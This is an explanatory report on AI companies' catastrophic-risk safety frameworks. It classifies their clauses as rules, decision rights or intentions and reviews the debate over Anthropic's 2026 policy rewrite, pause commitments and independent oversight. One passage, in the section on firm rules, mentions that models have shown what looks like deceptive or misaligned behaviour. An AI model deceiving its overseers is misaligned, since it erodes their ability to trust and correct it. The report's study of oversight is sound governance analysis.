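# Rules, decision rights and statements of intent in AI companies' safety frameworks

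## What a safety framework is and how its clauses can be sorted

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Companies give it different titles, such as responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of harm on a huge scale, such as thousands of deaths or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Frameworks most often cover the dangers of AI helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

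The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Anthropic's policy took effect the same month. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework in both its March and December 2025 editions. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the companies that had signed up at Seoul but published nothing, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later.

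Safety frameworks contain both commitments and statements of intent, and they have been described as both. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) refers to measures that developers "intend to implement". Anthropic called its 2023 framework a "public commitment" and added in the same sentence that it would evolve over time. A company that drops an intention has changed its plans rather than broken its word, so anyone checking whether companies did what they promised has to go clause by clause.

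### The if-then idea

Most frameworks share a core that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states in general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and protecting its weights, which are the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone who obtains the weights can undo the refusal training.

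The Carnegie paper gives an example in which the threshold is the ability to coach malicious actors until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

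Without a pause clause, "must have safeguards" has no consequence if the safeguards aren't ready. Yet this is the part that companies most often leave out. In METR's December 2025 count, all twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

The appeal of if-then rules is partly political, because people who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive can support the same rule. Those who expect them soon can support it because it would halt development when they arrive, while those who think the worry is premature expect it to require little more than some testing.

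The weak point of an if-then clause is its condition, which is hard to test directly. A direct test of the Carnegie threshold would have novices try to build and release a weapon with the model's help, which nobody can run. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as question sets in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the real task, but one that does well may or may not manage it. The trigger of an if-then clause can therefore be either a capability, which nobody observes directly, or an observable test result. The Carnegie paper recommends leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

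### Six questions to put to a clause

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The scores measure how much a framework covers and do not distinguish commitments from intentions. The frameworks' wording also makes the two hard to tell apart. The paper found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for a step as large as pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

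This report distinguishes three kinds of clause. A *binding rule* forbids or requires a specific act under a stated condition, so that an outsider could in principle recognise a breach. It may be a *prohibition*, which forbids training, using or releasing a model until a condition is met, or a *procedural duty*, which requires an act such as running a test or publishing a report. A *decision right* determines who may recommend, approve, veto, waive, review or amend. A *statement of intent* expresses a goal, hope or expectation that the company can fail to meet without breaching the framework.

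Six questions sort most clauses:

1. Who acts? It may be the company, a named officer, a board committee or an outside tester. If the clause names nobody and implies nobody ("risks will be managed"), nobody can break it.
2. What is the verb? "Will", "will not" and "must" suggest a binding rule. "May" suggests a decision right, as does "approves" or "waives" after a job title. "Aim to", "intend" and "expect" suggest a statement of intent.
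3. What triggers the clause? A date, a release or a test score is definite. "Severe risk" is not, unless the framework defines it somewhere.
4. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred?
5. Could an outsider see a breach? Anyone can notice a report that never appears. Hardly anyone outside the company can notice a test that its staff skipped.
6. Is there an exit, meaning a provision that lets the company set the clause aside while it is still in force?

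A clause's verb suggests how to classify it, but the other questions can change that classification. "We will take appropriate measures" is a statement of intent, even though "will" is the verb of a rule, because it specifies no definite act and it is hard to imagine conduct that would plainly violate it.

### Where the distinctions come from

The distinction between rules and decision rights comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he contrasts criminal law, which people obey or break, with the law of wills, which lets people rearrange rights and duties by following a set procedure, without requiring anyone to do so. Hart calls rules that confer such powers "recipes for creating duties". If the law requires two witnesses and a will has only one, the will is void, but the person who made it has committed no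 offence.

Decision rights in a safety framework are powers of this sort, except that ignoring them doesn't make the resulting action void. A badly witnessed will has no effect, but a model that the company releases without its safety committee's approval is still released. A right to approve releases therefore restrains the company only if the same clause or another one forbids release without approval.

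The line between rules and statements of intent resembles one that Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, drew between a morality of duty, which sets the minimum, and a morality of aspiration, which concerns excellence. Van der Burg's *The Morality of Aspiration* explains that Fuller pictured a single scale, with a movable pointer marking where duty ends and aspiration begins. Further up the scale, reasons have less force, become vaguer and leave more to each person's interpretation. People neglect essential minimum standards if the pointer is too low, but if it is too high, Fuller warned, "the rigidities of duty may reach up to smother the urge toward excellence".

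Two of van der Burg's examples apply directly to safety frameworks. In the first, the trade law scholar John Jackson warns that when a treaty mixes obligations with aspirations, states may treat their strict obligations as aspirations too. Safety frameworks routinely mix the two. The second is a Dutch law on medical treatment that required "the care of a good caregiver", an open-ended ideal, until a late amendment tied the phrase to the professional standard. Van der Burg thinks the amendment reduced an aspiration to a duty.

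The method of dividing a clause into parts comes from political science. In 1995 Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a "grammar of institutions" that divides a statement into the actor, a word such as "must" or "may", the act, the conditions, and an "or else", the penalty for non-compliance. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues later made the first attempt to code legislation this way, using two pieces of US law. The grammar classes a statement with no "or else" as a norm, not a rule, so nearly every voluntary prohibition in a safety framework would count as a norm. There are good reasons not to apply this distinction to safety frameworks. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a reply to Crawford and Ostrom, points out that outside routine behaviour one can always assume some "or else", so its absence from the text shows little about whether a statement is a rule. Hart makes the stronger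 point that a prohibition without a penalty is still an intelligible standard of conduct.

A company might also prefer vague clauses in good faith, for an economic reason. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set in advance (a speed limit), from standards, whose content a judge decides afterwards (a ban on excessive speed). Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are more efficient when the same situation recurs often. Models that cross a new capability threshold are rare and differ from one another, which seems to favour standards. But Kaplow assumes a court will apply the standards, whereas a safety framework is usually applied by the company that wants to release the model.

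### Three senses of "binding"

A clause can bind in the text, in practice or in law. It binds in the text if the wording leaves the company no discretion once the stated condition is met. It binds in practice if the company acts on it, perhaps because staff would resign or customers would leave otherwise. It binds in law if a court or regulator can penalise a breach. In this report, "binding" without qualification means binding in the text.

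Hart's *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a later chapter of the same book, shows why the senses need separating. A man who handed his money to a gunman was obliged to do so but had no obligation to. Someone who evaded military service had an obligation to serve, even if he was certain never to be caught. Similarly, a company may feel compelled to honour a clause that states only an aim, and may ignore a flat prohibition without consequence. Hart adds that people speak of *obligation* only where serious social pressure supports a rule, so a prohibition that nobody outside the company cares about is still a rule but may hardly count as an obligation.

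Legal force is the newest of the three. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most AI risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

### One clause, changed a piece at a time

The hypothetical clause "We will not release a model that passes test T until safeguard S is verified" is a prohibition. The company is the actor, the verb is "will not", the trigger is a test result, and there are no exceptions. Small edits can change it into a different type of clause.

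| Element changed | New wording | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | We **aim not to** release a model that passes test T until safeguard S is verified. | Statement of intent |
| Verb | We **may withhold** a model that passes test T until safeguard S is verified. | Decision right |
| Judge | We will not release a model that passes test T until **an outside laboratory has verified** safeguard S. | Prohibition |
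| Judge | We will not release a model that passes test T until **our safety committee has verified** safeguard S. | Prohibition joined to a decision right |
| Judge | We will not release a model that passes test T until **the chief executive considers** safeguard S **sufficient**. | Decision right |
| Exit | We will not release a model that passes test T until safeguard S is verified, **unless a rival has released a comparable model without it**. | Prohibition with a competitor clause |
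| Exit | We will not release a model that passes test T until safeguard S is verified, **unless the chief executive decides that the benefits justify release**. | Decision right |

The changes of verb are easy to spot, but the changes of judge are harder to notice because the original wording ("is verified") does not say who does the verifying. Naming an outside laboratory does not alter the kind of clause, though it makes a breach much easier to see. Naming the company's own committee adds a limited decision right. It is limited because verification is a matter of fact, so if the committee certifies a safeguard that does not work, someone can show that the committee was wrong. If the clause instead depends on whether the chief executive considers the safeguard sufficient, nobody can show that the chief executive did not hold that view, and the prohibition is reduced to a procedural duty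 to consider the matter.

The trigger needs the same scrutiny. If "passes test T" is replaced with "poses severe risk", the sentence still reads like a prohibition, but without a definition of "severe" no outsider could recognise a breach, and the clause becomes closer to a statement of intent. Thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

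Some exits weaken a prohibition more than others. Under the competitor clause, the prohibition applies until a rival releases a model without safeguards. If several companies adopt such clauses, each release of this kind can free the next company from its own rule. The chief executive's exit can remove the prohibition at any time, for a reason that only the chief executive assesses.

An exit can also come with obligations. METR's original 2023 proposal included one for a developer that believes its rivals' continued scaling is unacceptably dangerous and has exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. In some scenarios that developer may keep scaling, but it should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the exit and that its own scaling is no longer safe. The exit would replace the prohibition with a duty to disclose, which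 outsiders might find easier to check.

### Hybrid clauses

Many real clauses belong to more than one kind. In legal theory, *Power-Conferring Laws and the Rule of Recognition* argues that Hart's rule of recognition, which officials use to identify what counts as law, both imposes duties on them and gives them powers. The clause "The safety committee must review every model and may block its release" also combines a duty with a power. The simplest way to sort it is to split it. The requirement to review is a procedural duty, which the company can breach. The power to block is a decision right, so the committee breaks no rule if it never uses it.

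The most important kind of clause that cannot be split is a prohibition whose trigger the company judges for itself. For example, the company's own staff may run test T and decide whether the model passed. A workable rule is to read every discretionary word in the company's favour and then look at what the text still forbids. In this example, once staff have recorded a pass, the company may not release the model without the safeguard, so the clause is binding even though the company has discretion over its trigger.

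How soft a self-judged prohibition is depends on how well the company tests its models. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, a model that seems to lack a capability may show it under different prompts, with further training or with better tools. A company that tests half-heartedly can therefore avoid finding that its model has reached the threshold, and so never breach the prohibition. This is a reason to read the prohibition together with the procedural duties around it, such as how hard the testers must try, how often they must test and whether they must publish the results.

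All twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey provide for their own revision. If the power to amend counted as an exit, no clause in any of them would be binding, and the word "binding" would be useless for sorting clauses. It is better to treat an amendment as an event that changes a clause, and to record it when it occurs.

### Five outcomes

Five labels cover what can become of a clause:

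- **Kept.** The condition arose and the company did what the clause required.
- **Changed before it applied.** The company amended or deleted the clause before the condition arose.
- **Breached.** The condition arose while the clause was in force, and the company did something else.
- **Disputed.** The company and its critics disagree about whether the condition arose, or whether what the company did was enough, and the public evidence does not settle it.
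- **Never tested.** The condition has not arisen.

Suppose a model passes test T on Monday, the company deletes the invented clause on Tuesday, and it releases the model on Wednesday. The company would argue that no rule was in force on Wednesday, and critics would answer that the rule had applied since Monday, so the fair label is "disputed". An amendment made well before any model came close to passing the test is different, though not always innocent. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening unless the company logs its changes and gives reasons.

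The labels suit binding rules best. A company that misses a goal it announced has not breached anything, so a statement of intent is more usefully assessed by whether the company reached the goal. A decision right can be assessed by whether the person or body that held it ever used it.

The "kept" clauses also don't all carry the same weight. Hart observes that duties typically involve sacrifice, since they can conflict with what the person bound by them wants to do. A company that had safeguard S ready months early gave up nothing by waiting for it. Waiting is stronger evidence that the company treated the clause as a duty if the model was finished, the safeguard was not, and a rival was about to release.

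## Three views of what a framework should contain

People who take safety frameworks seriously disagree about what matters most in them. Some favour prohibitions that a company fixes before it needs them. Others prefer goals that the company can revise, backed by frank public reports on risk. Still others think the wording matters less than whether somebody outside the commercial chain of command can block a decision. The dispute became concrete in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and adopted public goals and regular risk reports instead.

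The camps overlap. Holden Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments and later, as an Anthropic employee, led the February rewrite. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind the original idea, wanted both firm thresholds and independent oversight of any change to them. Almost everyone involved says voluntary policies will not be enough in the long run.

### Firm rules fixed in advance

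The case for firm rules is that a company should set them while a dangerous model is still years away, when it can decide calmly what would be too dangerous and gives up little by committing. Later it will have a finished model, impatient investors and a rival about to launch, which will make it harder to decide well where the line should be. Anthropic once presented its own policy in this spirit. Its 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

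A rule like this can be useful even if it never causes a pause, because the prospect of a pause gives the people who build safeguards a deadline. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years can work out what staff and security it will need by then. The Carnegie paper quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3, its next tier of safeguards.

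Firm rules also make it easier for outsiders to press a company on safety. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a concrete public policy creates a focal point for debate and pressure, whereas a vague promise to improve safety later does not. He liked that Anthropic's policy named test results that would trigger stricter safeguards, and he put the chance that this trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He guessed that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but added that this could still leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% chance of extinction.

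Without a fixed threshold, a company can gradually get used to danger. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that giving up yes-or-no thresholds might have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short 2025 essay, imagines that in 2020 somebody had written a rule to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done that, or nearly, and the essay urges companies to act as if they had signed the rule. The example could also be a sign that people in 2020 would have set the threshold in the wrong place, but it does show how easily a threshold moves when nobody has written it down.

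The last argument for rules is that a competitor can match a commitment such as "we will not release X without Y", and a legislature can copy it, while an attitude is hard to match. The Carnegie paper expressed hope for a "race to the top" in which developers compete to have strong safeguards.

The fullest defence of firm rules since the rewrite is *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Much of it is about how people relied on the company's assurances. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that stress-tests alignment methods, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read them. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound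 the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to resist the Sirens. People chose jobs and allies partly because of such assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted in the post, adds that the assurances were also used to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to impose hard regulation.

Anthropic's staff dispute some of this. Hubinger says he had claimed only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. His colleague Drake Thomas concedes that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and thinks this showed poor judgement.

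Mowshowitz's other main argument is that no court could enforce the old policy, so the only penalty for dropping a promise was public anger. Karnofsky regrets that so many people treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable. In Mowshowitz's view, that reaction was how the policy was enforced, and a company that asks people to stop reacting this way is asking them to stop enforcing its promises. He accepts that public goals make a company more likely to act, but thinks they do little to bind it once it decides it would rather not.

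The best objection to such rules is that a company can delete any rule it wrote for itself, so the rule is weakest when it is most needed. The critics partly accept this. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep its old commitments purely because it made them, if that means a pause that makes no sense. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should face consequences for breaking its word. Early advocates hoped for much more than this, because they wanted a rule that would hold under pressure. The critics' remaining argument is that companies should promise less and be punished if they go back on what they promise.

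One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out a flaw in using anger to punish companies that break safety promises. The anger falls hardest on the company that promised most, and it spares a developer that never took such promises seriously.

### Revisable goals with candid reporting

Karnofsky was never as committed to strict rules as some readers thought. In the Carnegie paper, he had already warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning. Three months later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that early release and iteration might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. By 2026, after more than a year at Anthropic, he thought binding commitments were harder to get right than he had supposed. A rule makes the wrong thing harder to do later if the people who wrote it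 foresaw the future correctly, but it makes the right thing harder to do if they didn't.

Karnofsky draws the lesson from three cases inside Anthropic. The old policy called for strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusal training) in conversations about chemical and biological weapons. That goal was demanding but proved achievable. It needed help from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have met it without a written policy. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

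Security went less well. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop sophisticated insiders, and Karnofsky worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from more routine improvements that would have helped against many threats.

But people generally took the next tier to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time available without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. So the goal did not motivate anyone. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon. He compares this to a runner who finishes faster when chasing a personal best than when chasing a world record.

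Anthropic (2026) made a similar case when it announced the new policy. The company had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, with evidence it could take to governments and other developers. Instead it met what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to gather better evidence, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before the results are.

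The company's answer is to publish goals it describes as nonbinding, publicly grade its own progress, and issue a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that the leadership had publicly backed a goal. If so, embarrassment and poor performance reviews might replace much of the threat of a pause. He says this is an open question.

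One objection is that such a system depends on trust. Anthropic wants developers at high capability levels to make a "strong argument" that they have the risk under control, and Mowshowitz, in a second post on the rewrite, asks who decides whether an argument is strong. Presumably Anthropic decides in its own case. A company that needs to convince only itself can always do so if the stakes are high enough, and readers who trust Anthropic to be honest may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI as much. Karnofsky responds that outsiders can compare the reports companies publish, and that one company's good report will put pressure on the others. That is plausible where the public is paying attention, but he agrees that the text of the policy does not force anyone to write a good report.

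### When a threshold costs too much to cross

Another argument for revisable goals is that firm rules can bias the judgments they depend on. The company's own staff judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it would force the company to halt development, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't, and when the evidence is ambiguous, even an honest person can reach that conclusion. This incentive is stronger when the rule is firmer and when following it would hurt the company more.

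Karnofsky reports that as the higher thresholds came closer at Anthropic, he sensed enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. His testimony is some evidence of the pressure, since he was there and the admission is unflattering, but he was also arguing for the change that this pressure is supposed to justify.

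Companies should find it easier to be candid in a risk report if nothing in it can block a release. Mowshowitz agrees that such a report is more likely to be honest and complete. But an honest report of serious danger then has no automatic effect.

A company that judges its own test results is tempted to interpret ambiguous ones in its favor. One could keep the rule and have someone outside the company judge the results. The science would still be ambiguous, but the judge would have no stake in how to resolve it. A commentator called aysja, whom Mowshowitz cites, goes further, arguing that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, that alone suggests voluntary self-governance has failed.

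### The collective-action argument, step by step

The main argument against promising to pause unilaterally would apply even to a company that had good incentives and measured its models perfectly. Anthropic and Karnofsky make this argument in several places, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. *(Empirical, and hardly disputed.)*
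2. At higher capability thresholds, adequate safeguards are so demanding that a company acting alone could meet the standard only by pausing or slowing sharply. *(Empirical.)*
3. If one company pauses, its rivals carry on. *(Empirical: a forecast.)*
4. The rivals that pull ahead are less careful than the company that paused. *(Empirical: a comparison.)*
5. A lone pause does little to persuade governments or other developers to act. *(Empirical: a forecast.)*
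6. The paused company loses much of its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence others, and this loss outweighs the risk that it avoids creating. *(Partly empirical, partly a judgement about how to weigh different risks.)*
7. So a lone pause is likely to leave the world no safer, and perhaps less safe. *(Follows if the steps above hold.)*
8. A company should not promise to do something that would leave the world less safe. *(A value judgement.)*
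9. So it should not promise to pause regardless of what others do. *(Conclusion.)*

For step 2, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is good evidence about the top of the scale, but weaker evidence about the intermediate levels.

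Step 3 depends on what the rivals want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race if left to itself, but both would prefer that both hold back, so an enforceable agreement would help them. Karnofsky denies that AI companies are in this position. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would welcome a competitor's pause as an opportunity.

Later statements by the companies' leaders suggest otherwise, on the surface. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details still needed work. Anthropic had already said in June, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*,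 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If they mean it, what they lack is a way to check on one another, and the dilemma is real after all. Such statements are easy to make, though, and Amodei also said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down.

Step 4 is the most awkward because every developer can believe it. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will conclude that it must not fall behind them, and the rivals can reason the same way, though they cannot all be right about being more careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the result as each actor, in presumed good faith, moving faster than any of them thinks wise. Step 4 therefore needs outside evidence about which companies are more careful, and the argument includes none.

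People who otherwise agree are divided on step 5. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), think a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and could have galvanised action on the collective problem that makes pausing unattractive. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the present climate. He sees a wide gap between the point where a company can no longer show that its models are safe and the point where it can convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused between those points would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He allows that a lone pause could be right some day, but thinks no one can specify the circumstances in advance.

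Even if every step holds, the argument counts only against an unconditional promise, not against one such as "we will pause if the other leading developers do". METR's 2023 proposal had an exit clause for much the same reason, and so did Anthropic's old policy. Mowshowitz accepts a commitment that depends on rivals if the company says so plainly from the start. He objects that Anthropic's old clause read like a provision for emergencies, whereas the company is now prepared to reach dangerous thresholds first.

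A company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should also be pressing hard for that action. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fall short of what its own reasoning implies, though they acknowledge that the politics are difficult.

### How two sceptics came round

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were at first rather negative about the rewrite, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. After studying it more closely, they became more favourable, mainly because they came to value the public goals and risk reports, which make the company more transparent. The loss of the commitment also worried them less than it worried others, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and the exit clause had always made the commitment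 conditional.

They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exit clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company will not keep.

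The comparison leaves out at least one option, in which Anthropic kept the prohibition and its exit clause but let someone else decide whether the exit conditions were met. That would have dealt directly with the temptation in the middle option. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's answer is that no well-established organisations do broad external review. Karnofsky adds a practical difficulty, which is that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could act as reviewers. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help to create suitable reviewers, for instance by committing to use them.

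Their support remains conditional. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They would also have liked more promises that would burden the company little, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before the release of models above a certain capability level. They also point out that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" for now, because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

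### Authority outside the chain of command

Some writers think that last worry is the whole problem. In their view, a prohibition that the company can amend and a goal that it can miss are both weak because the people who want to release the model also decide what the policy means. They care most about whether anyone else has the power to stop a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside the organisation can stop a training run or a release, rather than just recommend stopping it, and who outside can act if they disagree. They would not accept a description of a process as an answer. They want a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They call a power to stop that nobody has ever tried "a claim, not a fact". They don't treat a high number of stops as a mark of success, and are most interested in how many decisions changed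 after being challenged. Stelling and colleagues likewise distinguish between a committee and a responsible individual. They gave one framework 90% for having a risk committee but 0% for naming risk owners.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024) makes the clearest argument for independence, based on OpenAI's arrangements that year. A safety advisory group reviewed the evidence on dangerous capabilities and could recommend measures, and the board could overrule the company's leadership. These were formally two checks on the chief executive, but the chief executive appointed the advisory group, whose members had no protection against removal. The board depended on that group for its information, so the chief executive also controlled what the board knew.

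Caputo models his remedy on American independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered fourteen-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed does not depend on Congress for its budget. An AI company could give its safety staff similar protection, have the board ratify their appointments, pay them from a fund independent of the company's growth, and let them report straight to the board. He accepts that this would slow decisions and thinks outside regulation would still be needed.

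In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter reply that the guardians of a company's mission may do too much and defeat their own purpose. They also share critics' usual worry that guardians will do too little because investors and staff put pressure on them. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to override it in defence of the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the brand would end its Israeli licence. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to go on selling in Israel permanently, which was the outcome the directors had set out to prevent.

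They see the same pattern at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of its controlling nonprofit fired Altman, apparently in part for safety reasons. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Several of the researchers best known for caution later left too, some to found competitors. The board had used its full authority, and the company may have ended up less safe.

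The two cases show that formal authority can fail when the people a company depends on refuse to go along with it. Even a board that can dismiss a chief executive needs staff who will keep working afterwards. But two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and one of them, a dispute over ice cream in Israel, has little to do with AI.

Anthropic chose a different compromise. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, appoints some of the directors, but a super-majority of stockholders can abolish the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and expect it to deter the Trust from rash action, though it would presumably deter some reasonable action too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These powers give the Trust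 more influence but don't themselves let it stop anything.

Law would solve the kill-switch problem, because stockholders cannot vote to abolish a regulator. METR, Christiano and the Carnegie paper all supported regulation from the beginning, and the Carnegie paper says that the state should hold developers to stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. But an article in Lawfare lists some difficulties with regulation: regulators may know much less than the companies, the companies may capture them, and research can move to another country. Mowshowitz would like the board, the Trust and senior technical staff to have a veto over every large advance in capability. He is uneasy about giving one to the government, because officials could use it as leverage for other purposes, and he admits that he has no solution.

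### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about what people and companies will do, and the record since 2023 can test it. Five points matter most.

1. **Do rules hold when they become expensive?** Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company will pause or slow significantly on the strength of a voluntary policy. Advocates of firm rules need at least some cases in which a company had a model ready, lacked the safeguard, and waited. Mowshowitz has promised to admit in public that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost.

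2. **Do people with authority use it, and does it work when they do?** A veto that nobody exercises may mean that every decision was sound, or that the holder did not dare. The test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, would help to tell these apart, but few outsiders can see that number.

3. **Do companies meet the goals they announce?** This is where the case for revisable goals is most exposed. If companies reach ambitious targets on time with no penalty hanging over them, Karnofsky is largely right about what motivates them. A company that softens each target as its date approaches would bear out the critics. Easy targets prove nothing either way.

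4. **Does law help?** Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic keeps its goals nonbinding to avoid breaching the new state laws, in which case legal force would make frameworks emptier. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) raises a different doubt: current laws have no answer to a company that rewrites its framework instead of breaking it.

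5. **Does the wording predict conduct?** Firm rules are worth fighting for only if companies that write them behave differently from companies that don't. Karnofsky now puts less weight on the text and more on whether a company employs people who believe in it. Mowshowitz partly agrees, since he expects Anthropic to do much better than its new policy requires simply because it will choose to. If they are right, a careful company with a vague framework could turn out safer than a careless one with strict prohibitions, and reading the clauses would reveal little about which was which.

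## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, clause by clause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy deliberately separated what the company promises from what it hopes for. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists it as the current version.

Since the rewrite, no clause unconditionally forbids Anthropic from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Two clauses can require the company to delay a model, and both depend on what its competitors are doing. Most of the other binding rules cover what Anthropic must document, publish or share.

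The policy's definition of catastrophic risk has also become looser. The 2023 version defined it with numbers, but Anthropic now uses the phrase in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Clauses that depend on catastrophic harm therefore require more judgement than they used to.

Most of the policy's important content is in fifteen clauses. They refer repeatedly to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

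| Clause | Kind | Trigger | Who judges the trigger | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
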